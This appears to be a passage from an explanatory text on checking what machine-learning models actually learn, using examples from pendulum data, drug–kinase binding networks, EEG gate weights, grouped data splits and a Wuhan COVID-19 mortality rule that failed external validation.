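The training data included no light bob on a long string. Shuffling can create unfamiliar combinations like this and distort an importance score, but this test uses one deliberately. Anyone can check the model's prediction by building the pendulum or calculating its period from the formula. The error comes from the students' data, which gave the algorithm no way to separate the effect of length from that of mass. If the students pair bobs and strings at random and retrain the model, splits on mass will no longer reduce the error much.

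The last row needs a different explanation. Hooker and Mentch write a tree's prediction as a weighted sum of training outcomes:

prediction = sum, over training cases i, of w_i × outcome of i

The weight w_i is 1 divided by the number of training cases in the leaf if case i is in that leaf, and zero otherwise. The prediction is therefore an average of periods that the students measured, so it can't exceed the largest of them, 2.01 seconds. Averaging over many trees doesn't change this. Boosted trees add up corrections, so this limit doesn't strictly apply to them. But all their thresholds lie within the range of the training data, so a 4 m pendulum lands in the same leaves as a 1 m pendulum of the same mass and gets the same prediction.

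Both forests are wrong by two seconds at 4 m, including the one that uses the correct feature. So the failure doesn't indicate a shortcut, and the 4 m test doesn't distinguish between the forests. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of period and length would do much better, with a slope of one-half and a prediction of 4.01 seconds.

The failure still means the students can claim only that the length forest learned a step function that closely follows the formula between 0.25 and 1 m, not that it learned the law. The formula itself is accurate only for small swings. A pendulum released from 90 degrees takes about 18% longer than the formula predicts, so a model that disagreed with it for such large swings might be right.

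### Editing a protein inside and outside its pocket

Biologists seldom have a formula for the right answer, but they may know which part of the input should matter most. For example, a drug that acts on a protein usually binds in a particular pocket. *ISAAC* (Tarantino, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used this to test three neural networks that predict whether a drug binds to a protein. The networks take the drug's structure as a string of characters and the protein as a sequence of amino acids.

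The proteins were kinases, a family of enzymes that many cancer drugs target. A database called KLIFS lists the amino acids that line each kinase's pocket, typically 85. The team could match the pocket positions to the sequence unambiguously for 208 of the 379 proteins in the test data.

For each pair of drug and protein, the team edited some amino acids in the pocket, either masking them or replacing them with chemically similar ones. They then made the same number of edits elsewhere in the protein and compared how far the network's output moved. Their "reasoning score" for each pair is

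score = |median change from pocket edits| / (|median change from pocket edits| + |median change from other edits|)

If the median change is 0.3 for pocket edits and 0.2 for the others, the score is 0.6. A score of 0.5 means that both kinds of edit move the output equally. The table gives averages over five training runs:

| Network | AUROC | Score, all edits | Score, masking | Score, similar replacement |
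|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepConvDTI | 0.876 | 0.414 | 0.402 | 0.427 |
| DeepDTA | 0.907 | 0.441 | 0.427 | 0.448 |
| TAPB | 0.882 | 0.521 | 0.440 | 0.586 |

DeepDTA was the most accurate network, but TAPB, whose design lets it give more weight to some parts of the protein than others, responded most to the pocket. Tarantino and colleagues conclude that accuracy alone doesn't reveal these differences, and the table supports this conclusion.

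It is harder to say that TAPB has learned how drugs bind. Its score was above 0.5 only when the edits swapped in similar amino acids. When the edits masked amino acids instead, all three networks responded more to edits outside the pocket. TAPB's advantage also varied between training runs. Pocket edits had the larger effect for an average of 53.5% of its inputs, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points across runs.

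The layout of the edits may explain part of the result. Of the pocket edits, 92% had an edited neighbor, compared with 20% of the others. DeepConvDTI and DeepDTA scan the protein through short sliding windows. If a window is eight amino acids wide, ten adjacent edits affect 17 windows, but ten widely separated edits affect 80. The scattered edits could therefore change the output more than the pocket edits, even if the network used the pocket well. Tarantino and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and suggest controls with the same layout.

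The score can also be low when pocket edits have large effects. It takes the median of the signed changes before taking the absolute value, so large increases and decreases can cancel.

The test also lacks measurements of how the edits affect real binding. A similar amino acid may fit the pocket as well as the original, and a change far from the pocket can alter its shape. Mutations with known effects would provide a firmer reference. In the kinase ABL1, for example, replacing the amino acid at position 315 can stop the leukemia drug imatinib from binding. A network that has learned the mechanism should predict that loss while still predicting that imatinib binds the normal protein.

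### Weights that a network learns for its own inputs

Some neural networks contain a "gate", which multiplies each input feature by a learned weight between 0 and 1. Training produces these weights without extra computation, so they would be a convenient measure of feature importance if they were reliable. Deshmukh, Brenner and colleagues (2026) compared them with refit importance in *Gate-Based Feature Importance in Simulation-Based Inference for EEG*. Their networks estimated four properties of simulated brain tissue from seven features of its EEG, the electrical signal at the scalp.

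Removing total signal power and retraining lowered R² by 0.21, about five times as much as removing any other feature. The gate-based score ranked signal power last or second to last. Over nine training runs, the rank correlation between the two measures averaged −0.61 for one type of gate and −0.56 for another. These averages weakened to −0.30 and −0.21 when the team used the gate weights without multiplying them by the size of each feature.

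The first version of the gate didn't reduce accuracy (R² was 0.792 with it and 0.791 without), so a poor model doesn't explain the disagreement. Later layers may undo the gate, since multiplying a feature by 0.1 and then by 10 leaves it unchanged. Deshmukh and colleagues say they haven't established what the weights track. Refitting is the better guide to what the network needs, but it doesn't make signal power a cause here, because in the simulation the tissue's properties produce the signal.

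### Keeping whole conditions out of training

A counterfactual input has no measured outcome. To compare predictions with measured outcomes, researchers can test the model on a real change in conditions that they kept out of training, called a held-out perturbation.

Suppose a region treats 40 of its lakes with a clay that binds phosphorus, and the share with algal blooms falls from 90% to 15%. Ecologists train a random forest only on untreated lakes, then test it on readings from the treated ones. If the model relies on phosphorus, it should predict fewer blooms. If it relies on distance to the nearest farm, it will still predict blooms at 90% of the treated lakes, because the farms haven't moved. The two versions might have been equally accurate on untreated lakes.

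Most datasets contain no such treatment, but they do contain groups. In a grouped split, all cases from one group go on the same side, as when the chemists left out every reaction of one additive. The choice of group decides which shortcuts the test can expose:

| Group kept together | What no longer helps the model | What can still help it |
|---|---|---|
| Substance | Recognizing a molecule from its other measurements | A style that many molecules from one research team share |
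| Laboratory | One laboratory's instruments and habits | A habit that all the laboratories have |
| Site | Local conditions and the local mix of cases | A national rule that every site follows |
| Period, with later cases for testing | Knowing what happened to similar cases at the same time | A quirk that lasts through both periods |

Deleting the column that names the group is a weaker precaution than using a grouped split. If water hardness differs between districts, a forest can still use hardness to identify the district and predict its usual bloom rate. A grouped split exposes this shortcut because the link between hardness and bloom rate in the old districts is of little use for predicting the bloom rate in a new one.

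A shortcut that all the groups share will pass a test on a group left out of training. If staff in every district mark a sample "urgent" when the water already looks green, a forest trained on nine districts can use that mark to predict blooms in the tenth, and it will succeed whichever district the ecologists leave out. The asthma pattern would also have passed a test at a new hospital if doctors there sent asthma patients straight to intensive care too.

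Grouping by district also leaves fewer tests. Three thousand lakes in five districts provide only five tests on an unseen district, so it is better to report each district's score than a single average. When the score drops, the ecologists should check the ranges of the features before they blame a shortcut. Trees can't extrapolate, as the 4 m pendulum showed, so the score may drop because phosphorus is higher in the held-out district than anywhere in training.

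Splitting by period matters most when conditions are changing fast. *Domain Shifts in Machine Learning Based Covid-19 Diagnosis From Blood Tests* points out that most earlier COVID-19 studies tested their models on randomly drawn samples, which ignores changes over time. The size of these changes can vary by place. In the hospital data in *Prognostic models for COVID-19 needed updating to warrant transportability*, 21.0% of New York patients died within 28 days in the first wave and 10.1% in the second, compared with 10.8% and 10.0% in the Netherlands. A model that had learned New York's first-wave death rate would predict about twice as many deaths as occurred in the second wave, even if it still ranked patients correctly. The same test in the Netherlands might not have revealed a problem.

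### A COVID-19 rule that traveled badly

Early in the pandemic, doctors in Wuhan needed a quick way to identify the patients most likely to die. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *An interpretable mortality prediction model for COVID-19 patients*, analyzed blood samples from 485 patients. They ranked the available measurements with XGBoost and kept three:

- lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that leaks out of damaged cells
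- C-reactive protein (CRP), a sign of inflammation
- the percentage of white blood cells that are lymphocytes

They reported over 90% accuracy more than ten days in advance, and said LDH alone was enough to identify most patients who needed immediate attention.

The final model was a single small tree. It predicts death if LDH is at least 365 units per liter. If LDH is lower, it predicts survival if CRP is under 41.2 mg/L or lymphocytes are above 14.7%, and death otherwise. A doctor could apply it by hand, which also made it easy for others to test.

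Chatterjee, Wilmink and colleagues (2022), in *Improving and Externally Validating Mortality Prediction Models for COVID-19*, compared the rule with age alone on the Wuhan data and on patients from two European countries:

| Patients | Deaths | AUC, Wuhan rule | AUC, age alone | Deaths the rule predicted | Survivors it predicted would die |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan | 154 of 344 | 0.868 | 0.833 | 144 of 154 | 38 of 190 (20%) |
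| Netherlands | 61 of 305 | 0.633 | 0.775 | 53 of 61 | 147 of 244 (60%) |
| France, intensive care | 42 of 116 | 0.552 | 0.645 | 39 of 42 | 61 of 74 (82%) |

(The last two columns are reconstructions. The paper prints two figures for the rule as "sensitivity" and "specificity", but they match the patient numbers and the AUCs only as the shares of "survive" and "die" predictions that came true.)

The rule came from the Wuhan data, so only the other two rows test it on new data. In both, the rule still predicted most of the deaths, but it also predicted death for most of the survivors. It was right for 49% of the Dutch patients, whereas predicting survival for everyone would have been right for 80%.

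The LDH readings show how this happened. In Wuhan, three-quarters of the survivors had an LDH of 312 or less, below the rule's cut-off of 365. A quarter of the Dutch survivors were above 433. The median French survivor had 389, so the rule predicted death for more than half of them based on LDH alone.

There are several possible reasons for the difference, and the studies don't fully separate them.

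**Severity.** *Predictive Models of Mortality for Hospitalized Patients With COVID-19*, which used patients from the same Wuhan hospital, attributes their high death rate to the number of severe cases the hospital admitted. But many of the survivors in these data had fairly normal blood tests. Their median CRP was 19, against 113 for those who died. In French intensive care, the medians were 136 and 146, and the median lymphocyte percentage was 9 in both groups. Everyone there was already very ill, so tests that measure severity could do little to separate survivors from those who died. Age also predicted poorly in France, which fits this explanation. The explanation fits the Dutch result less well, because age alone did better than the rule there. A yes-or-no rule is at some disadvantage on AUC, but a single age cut-off, which is also a yes-or-no rule, scored 0.75 on the equivalent measure.

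Yan and colleagues trained the model on each patient's last available blood sample, often taken close to death or discharge. *Machine Learning Based Clinical Decision Support System for Early COVID-19 Mortality Prediction* reports that the model's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.97 one day before the outcome to 0.68 at 17 days. Cut-offs that work for final samples may not work for earlier ones. But models can still be accurate with early samples, since other models trained on the Wuhan hospital's patients reached accuracies as high as 94% with tests from the first 12 hours.

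Laboratories measure LDH by different methods with different normal ranges, so an LDH of 365 may not mean the same thing in two hospitals. Treatment also differed between places and improved over time.

The Wuhan team's separate test set had 110 patients, of whom only 13 died, so chance could have affected the share of deaths detected. One more missed death would have lowered that share by about 8 percentage points.

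Refitting the cut-offs in each country would help distinguish these explanations. If the refitted rule worked, the markers would still be informative and only the old cut-offs would be wrong. *Prognostic value of serum/plasma neurofilament light chain for COVID‐19‐associated mortality* reports a similar test. A new model with the same three markers, age and sex reached an AUROC of 0.91 on its training patients and 0.88 on early samples from a second group, but only 0.60 on a third. The uncertainty range for the third group is wide, from 0.45 to 0.75, so that result is weak evidence either way.

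The cut-off of 365 behaved like a shortcut, but the association between LDH and death persisted. Patients who died had higher median LDH than survivors in all three countries (558 against 251 in Wuhan, 443 against 314 in the Netherlands, and 493 against 389 in France). But LDH, like TSH in newborn screening, is probably a result of the damage rather than its cause.

The Wuhan rule was not unusually bad. *Systematic evaluation and external validation of 22 prognostic models among hospitalised adults* (Gupta, Marks and colleagues, 2020) tested 22 models on 411 patients at a London hospital, using measurements from admission. No model was consistently more useful than age alone for predicting death, or than oxygen saturation alone for predicting deterioration. *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19* (de Jong, Rousset and colleagues) tested eight models on 46,914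 patients in 18 countries and found that performance varied greatly between data sources.

### Changing the feature itself

The strongest test is to change the real feature and measure the outcome. The students can do this with the pendulum in a minute by swapping the bob. The ecologists would randomly choose which lakes to treat for phosphorus and record the model's predictions before the summer. Without random selection, a town might treat the lakes that were already improving.

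The number of lakes needed depends on the size of the effect. If treatment cuts the bloom rate from 50% to 10%, about 17 lakes in each group give an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. If it cuts the rate only to 40%, each group needs about 385 lakes. A region may not have that many lakes, and few agencies would pay to treat them.

An experiment that ends after one summer may miss a real effect, because lake mud stores phosphorus and can release it for years. Clay that binds phosphorus can also cloud the water for a while, which slows algae by reducing light. Treating another group of lakes with a clay that doesn't bind phosphorus would help separate the effect of clouding from the effect of reducing phosphorus.

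Researchers can't change some features, such as the NMR shift, without changing something else too, and they can't change others at all. Nobody can randomly assign asthma to hospital patients, and a trial that withheld intensive care from patients with asthma would be unethical. Researchers can sometimes use a change they didn't make, such as a new hospital policy, but they then have to argue that nothing else relevant changed at the same time.

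An experiment on the lakes is also a more direct test of whether phosphorus causes blooms than of what the forest has learned. Suppose the treatment lowers the bloom rate by 40 percentage points, but the forest, given the new phosphorus readings, predicts a fall of only 5 points. In that case, phosphorus does cause blooms, as the ecologists said, but the forest has learned very little about its effect.
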